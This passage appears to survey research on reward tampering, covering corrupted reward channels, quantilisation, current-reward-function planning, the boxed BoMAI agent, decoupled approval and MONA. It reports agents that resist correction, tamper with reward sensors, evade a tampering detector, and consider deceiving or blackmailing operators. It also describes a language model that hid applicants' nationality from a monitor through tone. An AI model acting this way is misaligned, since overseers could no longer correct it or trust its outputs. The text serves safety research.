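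An agent that scored its plans with its present probabilities for the utility functions would gain nothing by shifting those probabilities. But over a longer life, it would expect to pursue different goals once it had learned more, so it would try not to learn, just as an agent with a fixed utility function resists correction.

Everitt and Hutter point out that some candidate utility functions can make the scheme fail. One of them sets utility equal to whatever number the sensor reports. This restates the proximal hypothesis as a belief about what people want, and no reward can count as evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little weight to matter, but they don't show this.

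### More than one step

The theorem covers only one action and one reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its running example, a child can ask only one parent which career to take up, and will follow that parent's recommendation. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 by the standard for bankers, and medicine would bring a reward of 1 by the standard for doctors.

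| What the parents would answer | What the child can do | Term for the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Find out a fact by asking either one | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Affect the result by choosing a parent, but not push it towards banking on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
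| The mother is certain to say banker, the father doctor | Choose banking by asking the mother | Riggable |

In the last row, the child isn't learning anything. Armstrong and colleagues show that when the learning process is riggable, an agent may even accept a loss that is certain under every reward function it is considering, to influence the result in its favor.

An unriggable process has the averaging property that Everitt and Hutter's constraint requires, but Armstrong and colleagues show that this property isn't always enough. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. The chance of each goal is still one half, so the swap passes the averaging test. But after the swap, an agent playing white has the goal that black wins,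 and vice versa. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

An uninfluenceable process rules this out. In such a process, the environment $\mu$ fixes the probability of each reward function $R$, and the history $h$ matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

A robot that learned this way would gain nothing from asking its owner a leading question, because it would treat the answer as evidence about what the owner wants. Somebody still has to supply $P(R \mid \mu)$, the probability distribution over what people want in each possible world.

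### True and observed reward

Value reinforcement learning assumes the reward is reliable unless the agent interferes with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. Each state in its model has an observed reward and a true reward. The true reward corresponds to the intended reward in the grid with diamonds and rocks. A corruption function relates the two rewards and can differ from state to state. It can represent a bug, a bad sensor, a deceived supervisor or wireheading. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

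"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Its first theorem, a "no free lunch" result, shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. A true reward of 0.9 in the first world becomes 0.1 in the mirror world, whose corruption function reverses the change so that the agent observes the same number in both. The agent must therefore behave the same way in both worlds. If it collects a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one, it collects 10 in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but it has no better reason to trust the reward for baking cakes.

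Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They consider a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Even this agent can lose $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it can lose 0.99 out of a possible 1.

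This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that such agents usually fail. The agent fails because its only evidence about a state's true reward is the reward it observes there. After visiting every state, it stays in one whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes elsewhere contradicts the false reward.

### Reports from several places

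The agent can do better if it learns about a state's reward from outside that state. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them is corrupt, and rewards are 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. Now suppose each state also provides a report on the other's reward, and these reports also give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Either value could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can be sure of the true rewards.

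Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. At most $q$ states are corrupt, so the majority of those reports must be right. If one room in the house might be corrupt, for instance, the robot needs reports on the shower from three rooms.

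They apply this condition to several ways of learning what people want.

| Source of evidence | Where the agent can learn about a state | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in that state | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | Mostly in nearby states | Often not |
| Stories about what people do and value | Almost anywhere | Plausibly |
| Careful human evaluations | In a safe place, such as the laboratory | Plausibly |

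Some researchers had argued that an agent that learns what people want by watching them has no incentive to corrupt its evidence, because its only goal is to learn the truth. Everitt and colleagues reply with an example in which a robot always sees a person choose the action that tends to lead to state 2. But the robot can observe a relevant choice only while it is in state 2, where its perception may be faulty. Either the person prefers state 2, or the person prefers state 1 and the robot is misreading the action. Both explanations predict the same observations, so if the robot considers faulty perception less likely, it stays in state 2 for good, even if the person prefers state 1. Everitt and colleagues note that this example is more contrived than examples with a faulty reward, so agents that learn by watching people may be less vulnerable.

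More sources generally help, and Everitt and colleagues recommend combining them, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, others' behaviour, stories and their parents. However, the majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots will give the same wrong answer wherever the robot is.

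### Choosing at random among good options

When the agent has only ordinary reward to learn from, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, an idea of Jessica Taylor's. The agent chooses at random among the good options instead of taking the best one it can find. In the simplest version, it visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one uniformly at random and stays there.

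Suppose that one state in 1,000 is corrupt and that high rewards are common enough for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the states to qualify. With a threshold of about 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. Otherwise it gets a true reward of at least 0.968. In general, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, and the average regret per step is then at most

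$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

which is about 0.06 in this case. The randomness helps because a maximiser doesn't meet corrupt states by bad luck. It goes looking for the highest number, and a broken sensor often produces it.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and with a "softmax" version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward after a million cycles, over 100 runs.

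| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three grids, so its own records would have looked excellent. Softmax did little better, which shows that the kind of randomness matters.

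With two and four goal tiles, the results are roughly what agents would get by picking at random among the good tiles and the corrupt one. The expected true reward is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ with four good tiles and 0.6 with two. With one it is 0.45, but the agents got less than that, and much less at the higher thresholds. The grids also have far fewer high-reward tiles than the theorem assumes, so its bound doesn't apply to them. Results varied widely between runs. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation was between 0.32 and 0.39, as one would expect if most runs ended on a good tile and about one in five on the corrupt one.

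How well quantilisation works therefore depends on how common tampering is among the options that look good. Everitt and colleagues think it plausible that wireheading takes a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, which would favour the quantilising agent. The simple version of the agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, including those its designer would least want it to enter. Everitt and colleagues call this version extremely inefficient and leave a practical one to later work.

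### What the data cannot supply

A value learner needs a prior over utility functions and a rule that links human signals to human wishes, such as "people reward what they want" or "people usually choose what they prefer". It can't get either from its observations alone. A utility function that starts with zero probability can never gain any, and if the rule is wrong, more data may only make the agent more confident in a wrong answer.

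Suppose an assistant repeatedly offers its user a choice between sound advice and flattery. She wants sound advice, but out of weakness she picks flattery 60% of the time. The assistant begins with even odds on which she wants. It could assume that people choose what they want 90% of the time, in which case each choice of flattery multiplies the odds that she wants flattery by nine, and each choice of sound advice divides them by nine. Or it could allow for weakness by assuming that she has a 60% chance of picking flattery if she wants sound advice and a 90% chance if she wants flattery.

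| Choices observed | Conclusion under the first rule | Conclusion under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (6 flattery, 4 sound advice) | 81 to 1 that she wants flattery | About 22 to 1 that she wants sound advice |
| 100 (60 flattery, 40 sound advice) | About $10^{19}$ to 1 that she wants flattery | About $3 \times 10^{13}$ to 1 that she wants sound advice |

An assistant that considered both rules would soon drop the first, because 60% is far from both 90% and 10%. But a third rule, under which she wants flattery but picks it only 60% of the time because she feels guilty, fits just as well as the second. More choices at the same rate could never distinguish the second rule from the third.

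Real systems face the same difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and its usual models assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these models. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that no realistic model will be entirely free of error, so it is crucial to know whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward.

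Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem remains even if the agent knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The agent sees only the behaviour $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play badly, or may be losing on purpose.

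AIXI relies on simplicity to deal with an unknown environment. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity in the same way and argue that it doesn't help find the right explanation of a person's behaviour. If a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, then so does the opposite planner with the opposite reward function, and adding two minus signs makes a program hardly any longer. Some useless explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. As with AIXI's prior, the result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language.

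A value learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, claims about people's goals or rationality that observation alone can't establish. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it. A designer would have to identify those shared assumptions and write them into the agent's rule.

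## Designs that remove the gain from tampering

A builder could try to isolate or encrypt the source of an agent's reward to keep the agent away from it. Everitt and colleagues, who used the grid of diamonds and rocks to study reward tampering, expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most such defences. They would rather build agents that gain nothing by doing so. Most designs of this kind keep an outside source of reward, such as an operator or a scoring program, and change how the agent uses its reward, how long the reward counts, or which action the reward refers to.

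### Planning with today's reward function

AIXI receives its reward as a finished number. Suppose the builder also gives the agent the scoring program, so that the agent can run it on the futures it imagines. Write $R(S_t;\theta)$ for the score that version $\theta$ of the program gives to the state $S_t$. A standard agent planning at time $k$ expects each future version of the program to score its own moment. The alternative is to score every future moment with the present version:

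$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k)$$

An agent that scores its plans with its current reward function gains nothing by making a later version of that function give higher rewards. Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function). They think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

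The agent still needs an assumption about how it will behave after the program changes. One variant predicts that its later self will follow the later program, so it tries to prevent changes, like the realistic agent with a utility function. The other chooses each action as if today's program would guide all its later actions too. Its calculations don't include changes to the program, so it has no reason to cause or prevent them.

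In the grid with one diamond and two rocks, where the program starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, the difference matters a great deal.

| Agent | What it does | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the diamond value and delivers everything | −1 |
| Current function, foresees changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and delivers the rocks | −2 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Lets the user correct the program, and delivers the diamond | 1 |

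The agent that foresees changes never rewrites its program, but it follows a mistaken program so strictly that the user would be better off with the standard agent. It also avoids the user, which Everitt and colleagues count as tampering. The agent that ignores changes does what the user wants here, but it has no motive to seek a correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would just deliver the rocks. It can also act inconsistently, carrying rocks to the goal area and then, after a correction, carrying them out again. It also won't protect a good program from an accident.

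Both variants assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other machines can read the program, as in the game where a robot trades cargo only with a partner whose code it has inspected. The agent might then rewrite its program to prove that it will cooperate.

A third design lets the agent plan for corrections without steering them. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

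None of this protects the camera, because a photograph taped over the lens would score as well under the current reward program as under a later one. One remedy is to score the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if a fixed rule for doing the task exists, some reward function of this kind always encourages the task, because it can give reward only while the agent follows that rule. In the grid with the fake diamonds, the function would reward an agent that takes one step up, walks right and then stops. But a designer who knew this route could program the agent to follow it directly.

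The other remedy, which goes back to Hibbard, is to score the agent's beliefs, so that it gains nothing by covering the lens. But the scoring program must be able to read those beliefs. If a robot records 90% confidence that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and further training makes it record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unaltered scoring program would reward it for believing the room is dirty. The designer therefore has to choose again between an agent that protects its predictive model and one that ignores changes to it.

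Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, an agent that ignores both kinds of change and has belief-based rewards would have no incentive to tamper with the program or its inputs. They derive this from causal diagrams and leave experiments to later work. The agent would still pursue its reward function exactly as written, even if that function was badly chosen.

### When people are the easiest thing to change

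Hibbard withdrew his proposal about life satisfaction because the agent would make people easier to satisfy. His *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) offers a way to avoid this flaw.

His agent calculates the value of each stretch of its history, stores these values with its observations, and learns a program that predicts both. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value, rather than searching through sequences of future actions as AIXI does. Such an agent can learn from its own record that more computing power leads to higher values. It lacks the computing power to learn this by simulating a more powerful version of itself.

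Simulated people inside the agent's model of the world provide the values by picturing a stretch of history and judging it. The designer must decide which people to simulate. If the agent simulates people as they are at each moment, it keeps up with their changing values but gains by making people easier to please. If it uses the people of a single date in each round of calculation, it has no such motive. But the designer wants that date to move forward as people change, and the agent may then have an incentive to delete the part of its own definition that updates the date.

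Hibbard's solution is to use people as they were just before each action, and to give the action a value of 0 if it raised the score by changing human values. The test compares two judgements of the same stretch of history:

$$\delta(n) = \text{value according to people at time } n \;-\; \text{value according to people just before the action}$$

Hibbard suggests three conditions. The strictest is that $\delta(n)$ never rises above 0. The second is that its sum over all later times is not positive. The third gives more weight to later times, which amounts to requiring that a line fitted through the differences does not slope upwards. Suppose the differences at three later times are −0.3, 0 and +0.2. The action fails the strictest condition because +0.2 is above 0, but passes the second because the sum is −0.1. It fails the third because the weighted sum is $-0.3 + 0 + 3 \times 0.2 = 0.3$,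 which reflects people's growing approval.

The comparison can't distinguish manipulation from education. If an agent taught people to read music and they then placed more value on a world full of concerts, the agent could receive 0 for teaching them. The rule also applies only to past actions, so it prevents future manipulation only if the agent's model generalises correctly. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it would, and suggests that people might have to settle for estimating the probability.

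### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is free to maximise reward but restricted in what it can affect while the reward still counts. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to leave before the episode ends, the door opens only after the computer has filled the remaining steps with rewards of 0 and blank replies.

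The agent chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. If this short horizon were the only safeguard, the agent could still gain by seizing the reward button quickly enough. The room rules out more plans, because nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Persuading the operator to go out and build it an army, for example, would not increase that reward.

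Cohen and colleagues call the agent BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. It plans with the single most probable model of the world instead of AIXI's weighted mixture. It explores by handing whole episodes to a human mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. The paper proves that these episodes become rare and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both results assume that BoMAI initially gives nonzero probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but they call this speculation.

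### The memory cell and the prior

There is a loophole because the memory cell that stores the operator's reward could change after the episode ends. BoMAI might consider tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later rewrites the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the history is consistent with both a model in which the reward is what the operator typed and a delayed version of the proximal hypothesis, in which the reward is what the cell finally contains.

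Cohen and colleagues try to solve this with the prior. Each model of the world has two work tapes. One is unlimited, but the model can use it only between episodes. The other has $\ell$ cells and is the only one available during an episode. A model's starting weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

with a further factor for the particular program. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, a model that needs 20 more cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $10^{-20}$.

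A model that represents only the room can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterwards. If a model has the agent's actions change the outside world in ways that affect the same episode's reward, it has to calculate those outside events before it can output the reward, so it should need more of the limited tape. BoMAI's prior uses memory consumption as a proxy for danger because programs have no labels that identify the dangerous ones.

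Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. Their safety theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more of the limited tape than the true model does. Given this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to seek power outside the room, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by "unambitious".

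There is little evidence for the assumption. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs with above-median performance on a public leaderboard for simulated tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, which is much weaker than a claim about every accurate model of a room. They describe the comparison as a proof of concept and invite further work.

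The theorem also gives no limit on how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. The mentor could teach it this through repetition. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, repeats the result without closing this gap and reports that no other single algorithm has a comparable guarantee.

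### What the room costs

BoMAI can still influence its operator, and it has an incentive to give answers that seem correct to the operator, whether or not they are. Cohen and colleagues consider this deception tolerable because people can discover a faulty answer, come back better informed, and ask BoMAI in a new episode for the best argument against its next proposal. This works when people can test a proposal before acting on it, but it is less reassuring when the faults appear only afterwards, since a bad answer can do harm outside the box even if the agent had no interest in causing it.

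They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he left. This holds for an operator who understands the situation and stays calm under the threat.

The design also limits what the agent can be used for. A sealed agent can propose a cancer treatment, but it can't manage a warehouse or watch how patients respond. It needs a person in the room for any task a program can't score, and each task has to fit into one episode. BoMAI is also as impractical as AIXI, because it has to consider a vast class of models, including one that simulates the entire world, to be sure of including the true one.

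### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Robots and online assistants act outside a sealed room, where they may be able to reach whatever carries their feedback. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world with no protected reward channel, to study this problem. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes each feedback number, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the number for a single step, while moving the other falsifies every later number.

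*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes two changes to how such an agent learns. First, a supervisor gives approval instead of ordinary reward. The approval for an action already takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to maximise only the approval for its next action. Second, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

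Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to push the block. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pushing, but a push adds 10 to the next number the agent reads.

| Average number the agent reads for | Working | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the action it took | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled approval, if a push inflates only answers about pushing | 1 | 5 |

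In the first row, training makes pushing more likely. In the second, half the answers are too high by 10 whichever action the agent asks about, so each average rises by 5 and working still has the higher average by 1. The proof uses the same reasoning. In the REINFORCE rule, a corruption that is independent of the question adds a term whose average is zero, so the expected change to the policy is the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

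In the last row, the assumption fails. An assistant that persuades its user to approve of persuasion raises the answers to questions about persuasion in particular. Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but they suspect the method would still work if the agent rarely chose such actions. In the example, pushing averages $10p$ when the agent pushes with probability $p$, so working scores higher as long as $p$ is below 0.1.

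They tested the method on a task in REALab. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The agents used either Q-learning or policy gradients, the family that includes REINFORCE.

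| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards, out of its reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

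The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental. The best decoupled agent matches that rate. Much of the improvement over ordinary reward comes from approval alone. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't cross the room to reach a block, although it picks one up if its route to the apples passes close by. Decoupling removes most or all of the remaining excess over 6%.

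Penalizing an agent for detected tampering can teach it to evade the detector. In a test on an agent trained without the detector, the detector caught every episode with tampering. The agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment favored the approval agents because their approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody carried out, often without seeing where they would have led. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score.

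### Approval for one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply one-step approval to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA strengthens action $a_i$ only according to

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training favours those plans only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

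Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for example by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. The method therefore targets multi-step tricks, in which an early action helps the agent only because of a later one.

Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test of MONA is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode should end after one box, when the camera detects it falling in, but an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can score twice. Even if this trick takes 50 extra steps, the agent loses 0.5 points and gains 1, so an agent that looks far enough ahead learns it. A MONA agent gets no immediate reward or approval for blocking the camera,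 so it delivers one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the trick.

In the second test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received a reward between 0 and 1 for writing valid, correct tests, and another between 0 and 1 for the share its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made it easy to write a program that passed. On average over ten runs of each method, the ordinarily trained model's measured reward was higher than the MONA model's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training had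 something to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

In the third test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It conveyed the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. One applicant, a teacher, earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113 a year. When the application described her as Welsh, the rewritten text was positive about her finances, and when it described her as English, the rewritten text was negative about her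 low disposable income. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

The experiment is better evidence that ordinary training can connect two steps through a hidden signal than that monitoring causes the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

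Approval must also not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the copy's loan decision. The problem returned because the model learned to encode nationality for the frozen copy.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as a program that recognises the expected test cases and prints stored answers. It also rules out good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant, and an agent trained for human approval would probably never learn to play it. Because MONA loses such plans, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring instead. Since MONA only changes what is rewarded in training, a network could still pursue tricks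 for other reasons, as Turner's distinction between reward and learned goals would suggest.

### Which link each design protects

The table compares the designs by the links in the cleaning robot's chain, from the camera to the agent's input, and adds the person who gives or corrects the reward.

| Design | Where tampering no longer pays | Where it can still pay |
|---|---|---|
| Current function, foresees changes | The program, memory cell and input | The camera, and the person who corrects the program |
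| Current function, ignores changes | The program, memory cell and input, and the person who corrects the program | The camera |
| Belief-based reward | The camera | Beliefs that the scoring program misreads |
| Hibbard's self-modelling agent | The people who supply the values, if the model generalises well | Changes to people that the model fails to recognise |
| BoMAI | Anything it can reach only through the outside world | The operator in the room |
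| Decoupled approval | Any link where tampering shifts all answers equally | A supervisor whom it can persuade to favour particular actions |
| MONA | Any link that takes more than one step to exploit | Any link it can exploit in one step, including the overseer |

Belief-based reward works well with planning that uses the current reward function, because it removes the gain from tampering with the camera, which such planning does not. Decoupled approval already includes MONA's restriction to one step, and it adds protection when the agent could tamper within that step.

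Combining these designs is less effective against persuasion. A single text can mislead BoMAI's operator or MONA's overseer before either gives a score, and decoupling doesn't help if the text changes which actions the supervisor favours. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend using MONA alongside scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge alone.
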